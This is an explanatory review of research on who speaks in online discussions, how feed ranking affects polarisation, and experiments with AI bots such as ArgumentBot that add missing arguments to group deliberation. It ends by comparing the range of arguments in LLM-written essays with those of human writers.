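A small share of users writes many of the comments that others read. *Disproportionate Voices* (Kim and Noh, 2025) analysed 260 million comments that 6.2 million people left on Naver News, South Korea's largest news platform, between 2008 and 2020. The most active tenth of commenters wrote 50 per cent of the comments, and the least active half wrote 15 per cent. The imbalance was greatest in political news, grew with a story's popularity and rose sharply during presidential elections. Since almost everyone in South Korea can get online, Kim and Noh think the imbalance mainly reflects people's preferences. These figures leave out readers who never comment, so the full gap is wider.

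Half of the comments don't necessarily contain half of the arguments, because someone who posts the same complaint a hundred times adds only one argument. But the repetition can make rarer points harder to find, as the automated account's posts about house prices did in the town.

Researchers cannot learn from comment records why some people stay silent, because those people leave no comments. For *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment*, Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen (2025) therefore recruited people first and then recorded who commented. They randomly divided 520 American users of the discussion site Reddit among six private forums. Over four weeks in 2024, they posted 20 political issues in each forum and surveyed the members weekly. In total, 331 people wrote 5,819 comments, and the most active person wrote 114. The other 189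 wrote nothing, though some had dropped out of the study.

Silent members were more likely than commenters to find the discussions toxic, disrespectful and unconstructive. But among commenters, those who saw the most toxicity and polarisation wrote the most. Hostility seems to discourage some people from commenting and lead others to comment more.

Commenters also wrote more when they thought the group's opinions were further from their own. That does not fit the "spiral of silence", Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann's theory that people keep quiet when they believe they are in the minority. But the forums leaned strongly left, so they contained few real dissenters.

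Oswald and colleagues tried two remedies. They paid members of two forums $2 for each day they wrote a serious comment, and reminded members of two other forums to stay civil. Payment made participation somewhat more equal. The reminders had no detectable effect, but this was a weak test because comments were already polite and only two forums received reminders.

Platform design also influences who speaks. Reddit users vote comments up or down, and participants in the experiment commented more after their earlier comments had done well. For *Understanding Online Discussion Across Difference*, Magu (2024) interviewed 20 Reddit users about discussions of gun policy and found that fear of downvotes made them hesitate to contradict their group. Magu also sorted Reddit posts about gun policy and found three camps: conservatives who favoured gun rights, liberals who favoured them and liberals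 who opposed them. Conservatives who opposed gun rights did not form a camp, although a conservative gun owner might have found their arguments the hardest to dismiss.

### What people choose to read

People tend to choose material that agrees with them, which researchers call selective exposure. The results are visible on Facebook, where users choose their friends, groups and pages. For *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) used data on all active adult users in the United States in the summer of 2020. Software estimated each user's politics, and the researchers then classified friends, groups and pages as like-minded, cross-cutting (from the other side) or in between. The median user received 50.4 per cent of their posts from like-minded sources and 14.7 per cent from cross-cutting ones.

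Only 6.9 per cent of the posts that the median user saw were about politics, so much of the like-minded material must have been about ordinary social life. For example, a holiday photograph from a conservative friend counts as content from a conservative source, even though it contains no argument.

A user's early choices on a platform can have lasting effects on what they see. *Neutral bots probe political bias on social media* describes an experiment with automated Twitter accounts that had no political preferences. The researchers started some with left-leaning news sources and others with right-leaning ones. Accounts that began on the right continued to receive conservative material, while those that began on the left drifted towards the centre. Because the accounts had no preferences, this difference came from where they had started. A chatbot that agrees with its users could similarly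 add to the effect of their own choices.

People also choose among the posts that reach them, so they may see an argument without paying attention to it. When Nyhan and colleagues experimentally reduced the number of like-minded posts in some users' feeds, those users saw more posts from the other side but reacted to a smaller share of them. They also reacted to a larger share of the like-minded posts that remained.

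### What ranking systems show

Most platforms use a ranking system that predicts which posts each user will click on, like or comment on, and puts those at the top instead of the newest. To isolate the ranking system's effect, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, switched some users to a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 American election. The experiment included about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram (Princeton SPIA, 2023).

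Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, gives the effects on what Facebook users saw:

| Source of posts | Ranked feed | Chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded | 53.7% | 48.1% |
| Cross-cutting | 20.7% | 18.7% |

Ranking raised the share of posts from both political sides and lowered the share from sources in between. It also made feeds more one-sided, but most of the imbalance remained without ranking, so the main cause was probably whom people had chosen to follow.

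A second team, led by Sandra González-Bailón and David Lazer, examined political news among 208 million American Facebook users. They measured segregation on a scale from 0, where liberals and conservatives get the same news, to 1, where their news does not overlap. When the team grouped articles by website, the news that the ranking system showed users was more segregated than the news their contacts had posted, but this difference disappeared when the team counted each article separately.

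Messing (2023), in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*, argues for trusting segregation figures calculated by article rather than by website. Suppose a video site carries one film in favour of closing streets to cars, which only supporters watch, and one against, which only opponents watch. Segregation is 0 when measured by website, because both groups use the same site, but 1 when measured by film. Messing used to work at Facebook, but González-Bailón and her colleagues also warn that grouping by website understates segregation. The finer measure makes the divide look larger and the ranking system look less responsible for it.

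Messing adds that neither measure captures Facebook's recommendations of friends, pages and groups. These recommendations help determine whose posts are available for ranking, so the platform partly shapes some of what looks like users' own choice.

Ranking had different effects on X, formerly Twitter. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) compared the first 100 posts in the ranked and chronological feeds of several hundred American users in 2023. The ranked feed contained 58 per cent fewer posts from news organisations and 27 per cent more from political activists. It also raised the conservative share of political posts, from 5.4 to 9.3 per cent for Democrats and from 52.4 to 54.2 per cent for Republicans and independents. Democrats therefore saw more from the other side, while most of the others probably saw slightly more from their own.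 Among activists' posts, however, ranking favoured each group's own side.

Posts in the ranked feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. A system that favours popular posts may show many people the same ones. Each user could then meet more arguments from strangers while the public as a whole paid attention to fewer arguments, though Gauthier and colleagues did not measure how much users' feeds overlapped.

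Results also vary between groups of users on the same platform. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* found that, for 51 far-left participants, ranking increased the visibility of far-left friends' posts by 22 per cent. It appeared to reduce the visibility of right-leaning friends' posts by 11 per cent, but the estimate was too imprecise to be sure there was any reduction.

### How one-sided groups become more extreme

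A one-sided supply of arguments can help push like-minded groups to extremes, an effect called group polarisation. In *Consensus or Diversity?*, Xia, Wang and colleagues give two psychological explanations for it.

According to persuasive arguments theory, the change comes from the reasons people hear. Suppose there are ten reasons for closing the town's main street and ten equally strong reasons against. Five residents who favour closure meet to discuss it. Each knows three reasons for and one against, drawn at random from these twenty.

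If the residents mention everything they know, the group misses a given reason for closure only if none of the five knows it, which has a probability of 0.7⁵, or 17 per cent. On average, the group hears 10 × (1 − 0.7⁵) = 8.3 reasons for closure and 10 × (1 − 0.9⁵) = 4.1 against. If they mention only reasons for closure, each leaves with an average of 8.3 reasons for and the one reason against that they already knew.

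| What each resident knows | For | Against | Lead of "for" | Share "for" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the discussion | 3 | 1 | 2 | 75% |
| After, if they mention everything | 8.3 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 67% |
| After, if they mention only reasons for closure | 8.3 | 1 | 7.3 | 89% |

If residents share all their reasons, the effect depends on how they weigh them. The number of reasons for closing the street minus the number against doubles, but the share of reasons that favour closure falls. Residents who go by the difference would become keener on closure, while those who go by the share would become less keen. If residents keep quiet about the other side's reasons, both the difference and the share rise, so the theory predicts that both groups would become keener.

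In both cases, each resident knows at least twice as many arguments as before. A person can therefore learn a wider range of arguments while their opinion becomes more extreme.

The other explanation, social comparison, doesn't depend on new arguments. People notice where the group stands and adjust, because they conclude that the group is right or want its approval. Suppose three residents rate their support for closure at 5, 7 and 9 out of 10. If all three moved to the average of 7, they would agree more without becoming more extreme as a group. But if the resident at 5 moves to 7 to fit in, and the resident at 9 sees no reason to move, the average rises to 7.7.

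The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made these ideas politically prominent. In *Republic.com 2.0* (2007), as Messing recounts, he warned that the internet would make it easier for people to shut themselves in "information cocoons" and "echo chambers", and that this could polarise them. Sara Hobolt, Katharina Lawall and James Tilley (2024) tested part of the argument in Britain by assigning party supporters to discuss a policy either with their own side or in a mixed group. The like-minded groups ended up more polarised than the mixed ones, in both their policy views and their feelings about the other side.

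Talking with political opponents may reduce polarisation for reasons other than the arguments they offer. *Cross-partisan discussions reduced political polarization between UK voters*, an experiment with online conversations between supporters of different parties, found that the conversations reduced polarisation less when the partners disagreed. If opposing arguments were the main cause, one might expect disagreement to make the reduction larger. Perhaps discovering that an opponent is pleasant, or agrees on something, matters more.

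### Do different feeds change people's minds?

Nyhan and colleagues tested whether less one-sided feeds would reduce polarisation among 23,377 Facebook users over three months around the 2020 election. They moved posts from like-minded sources down the feeds of a randomly chosen group, cutting those posts from 53.7 to 36.2 per cent of what the group saw. The share from cross-cutting sources rose only from 20.7 to 27.9 per cent, because sources that were neither like-minded nor cross-cutting filled most of the space.

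Eight measures of political attitudes showed no detectable change. They included how extreme people's views were and their "affective polarisation", meaning how much more warmly they felt towards their own side than the other. The experiment was large enough to rule out all but small effects.

The arguments people saw may also have changed little. Control participants saw about 267 posts a day and treated participants about 255, so the treated group gained roughly 16 cross-cutting posts a day. Political content made up 13.5 per cent of participants' Facebook feeds, according to *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (Center for Social Media and Politics, 2023). If the same share of the extra posts was political, the treated group gained only about two political posts a day, and not all of those would have contained an argument.

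The chronological feed that Guess and colleagues tested did not detectably change polarisation or political knowledge either, although users spent less time on the platforms. In a third experiment, researchers removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds. The Center for Social Media and Politics reports that this cut political news by more than half and content from untrustworthy sources by 31 per cent. Participants lost useful information along with the unreliable content and ended up knowing less about the news. Their political attitudes did not change significantly.

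Meta, which owns both platforms, worked with the academics on these studies but could not block their findings. Iyer quotes the project's independent observer, Michael Wagner, who judged the work rigorous but thought Meta had influenced its agenda. The participants had also used the platforms for years before the experiments began. If a feed has already shaped someone's opinions and contacts, three months with a different feed may not undo that.

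The experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues supports this explanation. They randomly assigned 4,965 users to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one made opinions on policy and current events slightly more conservative, by 0.12 standard deviations. Switching the other way had no detectable effect. Neither switch changed affective polarisation.

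People who switched to the ranked feed started following more conservative activists, whose posts would have stayed in their feeds even if they had switched back to the chronological one. Users who had originally chosen the chronological feed may also have differed from the rest in ways the researchers could not measure, which could explain part of the asymmetry.

Experiments that changed the kinds of posts people saw have had small effects on hostility. Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to move posts expressing partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes down users' feeds on X for ten days. The gap between participants' feelings towards the two parties narrowed by 2.1 degrees on a 100-degree scale.

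In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) extended the method to Facebook, Reddit and X. They tested five alternative ranking systems with 9,386 users for up to six months around the 2024 election. On average across the five systems, the gap in feelings shrank by about 1.5 degrees. That is small, but by their figures it equals about two and a half years of the long-term rise in American polarisation. The browser extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw their usual feeds on their phones.

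Two of the five systems had statistically significant effects on polarisation individually. One ranked posts higher if they showed qualities such as curiosity, compassion and reasoning, and lower if they were insulting or outraged. The other inserted news stories from 95 credible outlets of varied political leanings, matched to the user's interests. The second system's success suggests that adding material can help without removing any. But the five systems together did not improve users' knowledge of the news or their empathy for the other side, and users reported slightly fewer positive experiences.

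The source and tone of the added material seem to matter. Chris Bail and colleagues reported in 2018 that seeing posts from the other side on Twitter could harden people's views, particularly among Republicans. By contrast, Ro'ee Levy's 2021 experiment with news subscriptions on Facebook found that news from the other side's outlets made people less hostile to that side, though it did not change their political opinions. Messing also describes an experiment in which David Broockman and Joshua Kalla paid regular viewers of Fox News, a conservative channel, to watch CNN instead. The switch generally reduced polarisation, though not on the usual measures of hostility. CNN could still influence viewers who had not chosen it.

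All these experiments changed the feeds of a small fraction of users, so they cannot show what would happen if a platform changed everyone's. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* points out that ranking also affects what people write. If angry posts reach more readers, people have a reason to write more of them. A participant with a less angry feed still sees posts written for the old ranking system.

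### Sealed-off audiences and added arguments

Most American Facebook users are not in sealed-off online audiences. Nyhan and colleagues found that only 20.6 per cent of them received more than three-quarters of their posts from like-minded sources. With 231 million monthly users, though, 20.6 per cent is nearly 48 million people. Most of the others did not have balanced feeds either, since only 32 per cent of all users received even a quarter of their posts from the other side.

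An individual article's audience can be more politically one-sided than the mix of posts a user sees. The Center for Social Media and Politics reports that many political news articles on Facebook reached mainly liberals or mainly conservatives, and that far more had an almost exclusively conservative audience than an exclusively liberal one. A user may therefore see posts from both sides and still miss the article that contains the other side's best argument.

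A person, a news service or a bot like the one Vuk and colleagues built can respond directly to that problem by supplying missing arguments. Suppose someone gives the five residents three reasons against closure that nobody has mentioned. If the group had been sharing everything, the lead for closure would fall from 4.2 reasons to 1.2. If the residents had mentioned only their own side's reasons, it would fall from 7.3 to about 4.6, assuming they listened.

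New arguments do less to counter the effect of social comparison. The resident who moved from 5 to 7 to fit in learns another reason to oppose closure, but does not learn that anyone respected opposes it. New arguments also do not make the discussion less hostile for those who stay silent, or reach people who do not read it.

Changing who speaks requires other measures. Oswald and colleagues suggest rewarding people for contributing and limiting how often each person can comment. Enríquez and colleagues describe deliberation platforms that already limit commenting, and some that ask people to engage with others' views before adding their own. Such rules could give the porter a better chance of being heard, but only if the porter decides to take part.

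## Does a bot that supplies missing arguments widen a group's discussion?

Vuk and colleagues ran two randomised experiments in the United Kingdom to test whether a bot could supply arguments missing from a group's discussion. The first, in July 2024, had 1,786 participants, and the second, in December 2024, had 2,611. The researchers preregistered both experiments, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance so that they could not search the data afterwards for a flattering result.

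### How ArgumentBot works

Participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Once four or five were waiting online, the software randomly assigned the whole group to a discussion with or without the bot, called ArgumentBot. Each group spent ten minutes in a chatroom discussing whether healthcare should use AI.

The bot's list of 38 arguments is drawn from the 66 experts' answers. Of these arguments, 17 are for using AI in healthcare and 21 are against it or about a difficulty with it. Many are familiar, such as faster diagnosis and lost jobs, but others are less obvious, such as a patient's right not to know about an illness that AI predicts.

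The bot posted one missing argument at a time, at two, five and eight minutes into the discussion. It phrased each as a question ("Have you considered reliability?"), added a one-sentence explanation, and did not ask anyone to respond.

In Study 1, the bot appeared either as "Alex", like any other participant, or as "Alex (Moderator)". Study 2 added "Alex (AI Participant)" and "Alex (AI Moderator)".

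After the discussions, the researchers removed the bot's messages and used GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI, to match each participant's comments against the same 38 arguments. The main outcome was the number of distinct arguments each participant mentioned, including those mentioned only in reply to someone else. Two of the researchers checked 100 comments by hand and agreed with the model on 80 per cent of them.

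### What the two experiments found

The last three columns of this table show differences from groups without the bot, in standard deviations. One standard deviation is roughly a typical participant's distance from the average. An asterisk marks a difference that is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

| | Distinct arguments per group | Arguments mentioned per person | New arguments noticed | Felt representativeness |
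|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Study 1** | | | | |
| No bot | 14.7 | | | |
| Alex | 16.2 | +0.16* | +0.18* | −0.06 |
| Alex (Moderator) | 16.2 | +0.33* | +0.24* | −0.11 |
| **Study 2** | | | | |
| No bot | 15.4 | | | |
| Alex | 16.2 | −0.01 | +0.29* | −0.07 |
| Alex (AI Participant) | 16.4 | +0.06 | +0.19* | −0.15* |
| Alex (Moderator) | 17.4 | +0.23* | +0.16* | −0.19* |
| Alex (AI Moderator) | 16.6 | +0.15* | +0.17* | −0.19* |

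Groups with the bot made between 0.8 and 2 more distinct arguments than groups without it, an increase of 5 to 13 per cent. Individual participants also mentioned more arguments in both studies when the bot was a moderator, but only in Study 1 when it was an ordinary participant.

The participants who met plain "Alex" in Study 2 reported hearing more new arguments than those in any other condition, yet they mentioned no more arguments themselves. They seem to have read the bot's arguments without using them. Their groups' average of 16.2 is still 0.8 above that of the groups without a bot, but with only about a hundred groups in each condition, a gap of that size could plausibly be due to chance.

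The chatroom highlighted moderators' messages in orange and left ordinary participants' messages plain. If people paid more attention to moderators, the colour may be some or all of the reason.

Telling people that the bot was an AI made no statistically significant difference to the number of arguments they mentioned. That is encouraging for anyone who must disclose the use of AI, as laws such as the European Union's AI Act can require. Disclosure might still slightly reduce the number, since groups with a moderator labelled as an AI made 16.6 arguments on average, compared with 17.4 for groups with an unlabelled one. The participants were discussing AI, and people might react differently to an AI that raises arguments about immigration or abortion.

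Vuk and colleagues had expected the bot to make participation more equal, but they report that it had no effect. However, their measure could hardly have detected one. They divided each participant's number of comments by the group's average and compared these ratios between conditions, but a group's ratios always average 1, however unequal the group is. If four people write five comments each, all four ratios are 1. If one person writes 17 comments and the other three write one each, the ratios are 3.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, which also average 1. The experiments therefore leave open whether the bot changed how evenly people participated.

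The researchers had also expected participants to find the discussion more representative with the bot. They asked participants how well the discussion represented their own views, how freely they could express themselves and whether the discussion included the perspectives of marginalised groups. The average of these three ratings fell in every condition with the bot, but the fall was statistically significant only in Study 2, for every version except plain "Alex". Participants in Study 2 also felt that opportunities to contribute were less equal. Ratings of the range of viewpoints the discussion allowed did not change in either study.

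These falls are small, but they are a problem for a tool meant to bring in missing perspectives. Vuk and colleagues suggest several explanations. Many participants complained that ten minutes was too short. The bot chose its arguments without regard to what people were discussing, so its messages may have felt like interruptions. The experts' list contained mainstream ideas, so participants with fringe opinions may have felt left out. The experiments did not test any of these explanations.

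### Repeating the bot or thinking of something new

The bot posted at most three arguments in each discussion. If participants only repeated them, a group's count could rise by up to three. The largest increase was two, so repetition alone could explain the whole result.

To produce the increase of 1.5 in Study 1, groups would have needed to take up at least half of the bot's suggestions, and in fact a little more than that, because some of those arguments would have come up anyway. Suppose a group has mentioned 5 of the 38 arguments after two minutes and would reach 15 by the end without help. Ten of the remaining 33 would then come up anyway, so the bot's first suggestion has a 30 per cent chance of being one of them and adding nothing.

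Vuk and colleagues also raise the possibility that the bot's messages gave people ideas of their own. In one discussion, the bot mentioned that AI is good at spotting rare symptoms. A participant agreed, added that AI would have much larger databases and suggested it could replace a nurse in detecting problems. Someone else then asked about mass unemployment among nurses, which the bot had not mentioned. In another discussion, the bot pointed out that AI can be hard to fit into existing healthcare systems, and the participants carried on talking about efficiency and jobs. These extracts illustrate what can happen but don't show how often it does.

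The researchers could separate the two effects with their existing data. They could leave the bot's three arguments out of the count in each group with the bot. For a fair comparison, they would also use the selection step to pick three missing arguments at the same times in the discussions without the bot, and leave those out too. Any remaining difference would come from arguments that the bot had not supplied.

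Repetition has some value. If the bot mentions the last bus and a resident says that it matters, the argument has become part of the residents' discussion. But a reply that dismisses the point in five words counts equally as a mention.

Perhaps any well-timed question would have helped. The groups without ArgumentBot had no bot, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of an extra participant. A useful third condition would have been a bot that posted three messages without arguments, such as "What else should we consider?"

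### What the fixed list leaves out

The researchers measured the bot's success using the same list that supplied its arguments, so arguments not on the list didn't count. Suppose a group without the bot makes 15 arguments from the list and 5 others, while a group with the bot makes 17 from the list and 3 others. By the researchers' measure, the second group's discussion would be wider, even though both groups made 20 arguments. This could happen if people spent time replying to the bot that they would otherwise have spent discussing their own experiences.

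Some of the arguments on the list also overlap. For example, it has separate entries for AI speeding up diagnosis and AI making diagnosis more timely, and for AI making diagnoses hard to explain and AI lacking transparency. A comment about waiting for test results could count as one argument or two, depending on how GPT-4o labelled it. Combining the near-duplicates would lower every group's total and might widen or narrow the difference between conditions.

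Vuk and colleagues chose AI in healthcare partly because people were still open to unfamiliar arguments about it, so the result may also not hold for topics on which participants took sides years ago. They might recognise the bot's contribution as the other side's talking point and ignore it. The groups also had no decision to make, so participants lost nothing by mentioning an argument against their own position.

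The experiments show that a model can usefully deliver a list of arguments that people supplied, but they provide no evidence that it could have written the list.

Using a list benefits the public as a whole. Arguments that nearly everyone thinks of are rarely missing after the first few minutes, so the bot mostly supplies less common ones. Different groups also tend to receive different arguments, whereas the chatbot in the earlier town example gave every resident the same three. If the same 25 arguments are missing from two discussions and the bot picks three for each at random, the two groups receive entirely different arguments about two times in three.

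That calculation assumes that the picks are truly random. The researchers' instructions left the random choice to the language model, which may favour some items over others. Using ordinary software to pick at random would remove this risk. Even with truly random picks, a fixed list cannot supply arguments that its compilers didn't think of. About a hundred groups in Study 2 each made some 15 arguments without any help, so most of the 38 listed arguments had probably already come up in at least one group. The bot made individual discussions richer, but it probably added few of the listed arguments to the total across all groups.

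### Later experiments with other bots

Vuk and colleagues released their paper as a preprint in June 2025. It has apparently not been published in a journal or exactly replicated by another team, though some later experiments test similar ideas.

The closest study is *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026), which added AI participants to conversations among people. Fewer of people's contributions went unanswered, and people expressed a broader range of ideas. Their ratings of the experience did not fall, whereas ratings of representativeness did in the ArgumentBot experiments. Some AI participants had no persona and mainly asked questions, while others played personas based on data about real people and contributed more opinions.

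The AI participants' contributions were less varied than people's, but the people around them began to make more varied contributions. This fits the idea that part of the benefit comes from getting a reply, since a person who gets an answer may stay in the conversation long enough to make a second point. A model with a narrow range of arguments might therefore still widen a discussion if it encourages people to say more.

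*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) tested a bot that helped people share what they already knew. In a chat-based experiment, 138 groups of three had to choose the best candidate for a job. Some relevant information went to everyone and some to only one member, so a group could work out the right answer only by pooling what its members knew. The bot summarised the discussion, nudged quiet members and argued against the prevailing view. It had no information about which candidate was right.

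With the bot, 56.5 per cent of groups agreed on the right candidate, compared with 32.6 per cent without it. Private messages to each member and public messages to the whole group both produced a significant improvement, though participants found the public version better to use. The experiment tested summaries, nudges and counterarguments together, so any one of them might have produced most of the gain.

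A bot that asks silent members for their views can add arguments that no list contains. Asking a silent porter, for example, may bring out the problem of the last bus, along with details that only the porter knows. This works only if the person with the missing argument is at the meeting.

### Speaking for people who are absent

Other researchers have used AI to imitate people missing from a discussion. In *The Empty Chair*, Fulay and Roy (2025) tried this at a three-day assembly where 19 students discussed how their university should cut its carbon emissions. The students had volunteered and were already committed to environmental causes, and no staff took part.

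In a one-hour session, students talked in four small groups while software transcribed the conversation, and GPT-4o described three people whose perspectives were missing. The students picked one persona and read what that person might disagree with or find lacking. The facilitator could then generate a question from the persona for a panel of experts.

The students rated the tool highly for sparking discussion of missing perspectives. One facilitator noticed them going deeper into perspectives they had "totally missed". The students valued the generated questions less and did not choose most of them for the panel, partly because they found them too general or too close to their own. The model's instructions to keep its questions "relatively general" may be partly responsible.

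Local small-business owners were among the most common personas, and at least two groups proposed a panel question about how the university's policies would affect such businesses. Each group may have gained an argument it lacked, but the assembly as a whole gained less than the sum of these additions because the arguments were much the same. ArgumentBot draws at random from a long list, which makes such overlap less likely.

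The assembly had no comparison group, so nobody can tell whether the students would have thought of small businesses by themselves in the extra half hour, or done better with an ordinary role-playing exercise. The students reported more empathy for people who disagreed with them after the first day than before it, but they had spent much of that day in other discussions. Fulay and Roy did not ask any real business owners whether the persona had represented their views.

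Xia and colleagues at Delft University of Technology based their personas on a survey of more than 12,000 Dutch people about climate policy. They sorted the answers into clusters and had a language model write a profile of each cluster. During a discussion, the AI looked for a persona whose views were missing, examined the conversation from that point of view and searched a collection of documents for evidence. It then introduced the persona and posted counterarguments.

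They compared this AI with one that summarised the discussion, pointed out common ground and suggested compromises. Four groups of four master's students discussed two Dutch policies: making homeowners improve their buildings' energy performance, and building more wind farms in the North Sea. Each group used one AI for one policy and the other AI for the other. Every discussion had five rounds, and the AI posted once at the end of each round.

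Most groups ended with a more moderate average opinion than they started with when the AI introduced absent personas. When the AI sought common ground, two of the four groups moved further in the direction they already leaned, most clearly a group in which three of the four members had opposed the policy from the start.

In a one-sided group, a search for common ground could plausibly encourage group polarisation through social comparison. The common ground is the majority's opinion, and a summary that highlights it shows the member outside the majority where everyone else stands. The students rated the persona-based AI higher for bringing in new arguments and, by a smaller margin, for making it easier to express a view that differed from the dominant one. They did not report more respect or empathy for other opinions.

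The study had only four groups, so one unusual conversation could change the pattern, and Xia and colleagues describe their findings as "descriptive rather than conclusive". Every group had an AI, so those that became more extreme might have done so without one. The researchers also measured opinions and impressions but did not count the distinct arguments in each discussion. The results are a reason to test common-ground tools on one-sided groups before relying on them, but they do not show that such tools cause harm.

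### Dissent in an unequal group

Sometimes the person with the missing argument is present but afraid to make it. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) describes an experiment in which Chiang and colleagues gave groups an AI devil's advocate for a risk-prediction task. The devil's advocate could improve the groups' decisions under the right conditions, because members examined the information more carefully, but these groups had no hierarchy that might have made members afraid to speak.

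Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, added such a bot to group discussions. At UNIST, a university in South Korea, they divided 96 people into 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The groups chose an employee to promote and a contractor to hire. The instructions led the seniors to prefer a safe choice and the junior a bold one. The seniors also decided whether the junior would receive a bonus, though in the end everyone received the same pay.

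Every group did one task without AI and one with it. In half the groups, the AI posted a counterargument to the majority after every eight messages, usually as a gentle question. In the other half, the AI did the same, but the junior could also send it private messages, which it rewrote and posted as its own. The seniors did not know about this relay, and the AI's regular counterarguments were meant to disguise which messages came from the junior.

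The table shows the juniors' average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, and how much they typed.

| | No AI | Counterarguments | Counterarguments and relay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe disagreeing | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Felt marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfied with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |

The relay seems to have increased participation, but the evidence is weak. Juniors typed more characters but didn't send more messages, and the increase in characters was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. It was much clearer that the juniors felt less safe. Lee and colleagues had expected them to feel safer, since the relay was supposed to protect them from retaliation.

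The interviews suggest a reason. Seniors often disregarded the AI. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one said. Juniors lost nothing when the group ignored a counterargument the AI had come up with itself, but when the AI was passing on a junior's argument, the junior had to watch the group ignore it and could not defend it without revealing its source. Juniors also had to wait up to eight messages for the AI to post, and the conversation might have moved on by then.

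Only 12 juniors used each version of the AI, so these averages are imprecise. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same laboratory, probably describes the same 12 groups, because the juniors' average for safety with counterarguments and the spread around it are identical in the two papers. Its apparent support for the finding that counterarguments improve satisfaction therefore does not count as a separate replication.

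The table's starting score of 4.25 for sense of safety averages all 24 juniors, but the earlier paper reports 3.67 for the 12 who later received only counterarguments. If both papers describe the same groups, the other 12 must have started at about 4.83. Their score would then have fallen by about 1.7 points with the relay, more than the table's average implies. Among those who received only counterarguments, it rose slightly, which could be due to chance.

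Neither version changed the outcome much, since about 80 per cent of the groups' final decisions matched the seniors' preferences. The seniors' dismissive attitude did not appear in the ArgumentBot experiments, where labelling the bot as an AI made no clear difference. Perhaps people with authority and a decision to make are quicker to dismiss an AI. But Vuk and colleagues recorded whether people mentioned an argument, which people can do without giving it any weight.

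### Choosing what the bot should do

These results favour a clearly visible moderator over a bot that blends in with the participants, and they give designers little reason to hide that the moderator is an AI. They also favour an AI that raises its own objections over one that presents a member's objections as its own. Where open dissent is dangerous, relaying members' objections through an AI might still be worth trying. Lee and colleagues suggest letting the sender check the wording and choose when the message appears.

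Vuk and colleagues would like the bot to respond more closely to the conversation, which might make it feel less intrusive. But if it always chose the most relevant missing argument, groups having similar conversations would receive similar suggestions, and the public would lose some of the variety that random selection provides. One compromise would be to find the five or six missing arguments that fit the current conversation and draw one at random.

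The bot's list of arguments should probably come from a wider group than experts. ArgumentBot could not have given a town the argument about the last bus unless someone had thought to ask a night worker. A large survey, like the one Xia and colleagues used, is more likely to include such an argument. Letting people add to the list during the debate would also bring in arguments that the organisers had missed.

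Adding arguments can leave a group less time to discuss each one. The groups without a bot in Study 2 already made 15.4 distinct arguments in ten minutes, or one every 39 seconds. In *Ethics Training Agents* (2026), students who discussed ethical questions with AI agents that had different areas of expertise valued the range of views but found that it sometimes came at the expense of depth. A bot could post fewer arguments, or wait until the group starts repeating itself.

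The bot could also ask the group to respond to an argument before moving on. Lee and colleagues propose that members write a short reply to each counterargument, or update their ratings of the options, before they vote. Nobody has yet tested whether this step makes people think harder or just adds work. It would at least record which arguments the group had answered or ignored.

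## Do language models reproduce the range of arguments people make?

A bot like ArgumentBot needs a list of arguments. Vuk and colleagues got theirs by asking 66 experts, which takes time. A language model could write a list in seconds, but that list would be a good substitute only if it contained most of the arguments people would have supplied. Researchers can test this by giving models questions that people have already debated.

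### One answer from each model

Kim and colleagues took their questions from two series of published debates. One was *Room for Debate*, a *New York Times* feature that ran until 2018 and printed short essays by invited writers. The sample has 195 of these debates and 1,039 essays, or about five per debate. The other was the *Boston Review*'s forums, in which commissioned writers reply to a lead essay. The sample has 61 forums and 448 responses, which are typically about three times as long as the newspaper essays.

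The five models were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M2.7, all recent when the paper appeared in June 2026. In the simplest condition, each model received only the question and wrote several essays independently. The researchers then picked each model's most typical main argument and compared these five with those of the human writers.

In the newspaper debates, 65.3 per cent of the human main arguments were unique, meaning that no other writer in the debate had made substantially the same one. For the models, the figure was 3.4 per cent. In the *Boston Review* forums, the figures were 78.6 per cent for people and 18.4 per cent for models, and the human rate was higher in 58 of the 61 forums.

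The models rarely made strange arguments. In the newspaper debates, 77 per cent of their typical arguments matched one that a human writer had made, but five models from five companies usually produced the same argument. On questions with two clear sides, 63.4 per cent of the models' essays strongly supported or opposed the proposal, compared with 76.1 per cent of the human essays.

### How fair is the comparison?

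The gap between 65.3 and 3.4 per cent probably exaggerates how much more varied people are than models, for two reasons.

Editors chose the human writers, and an editor who has already invited someone to argue that a street closure would protect children's health has little reason to invite a second person to say the same. Suppose 40 per cent of the town's residents would cite fumes, 40 per cent would cite lost trade, and the other 20 per cent would each give a different argument. Five residents picked at random would have an expected unique rate of 30 per cent. An editor who invited one resident from each of the two large camps and three of the others would get 100 per cent. Nobody has measured how much editors raised the rate in these debates, but the human figure comes from panels they selected, and five members of the public might repeat one another much more.

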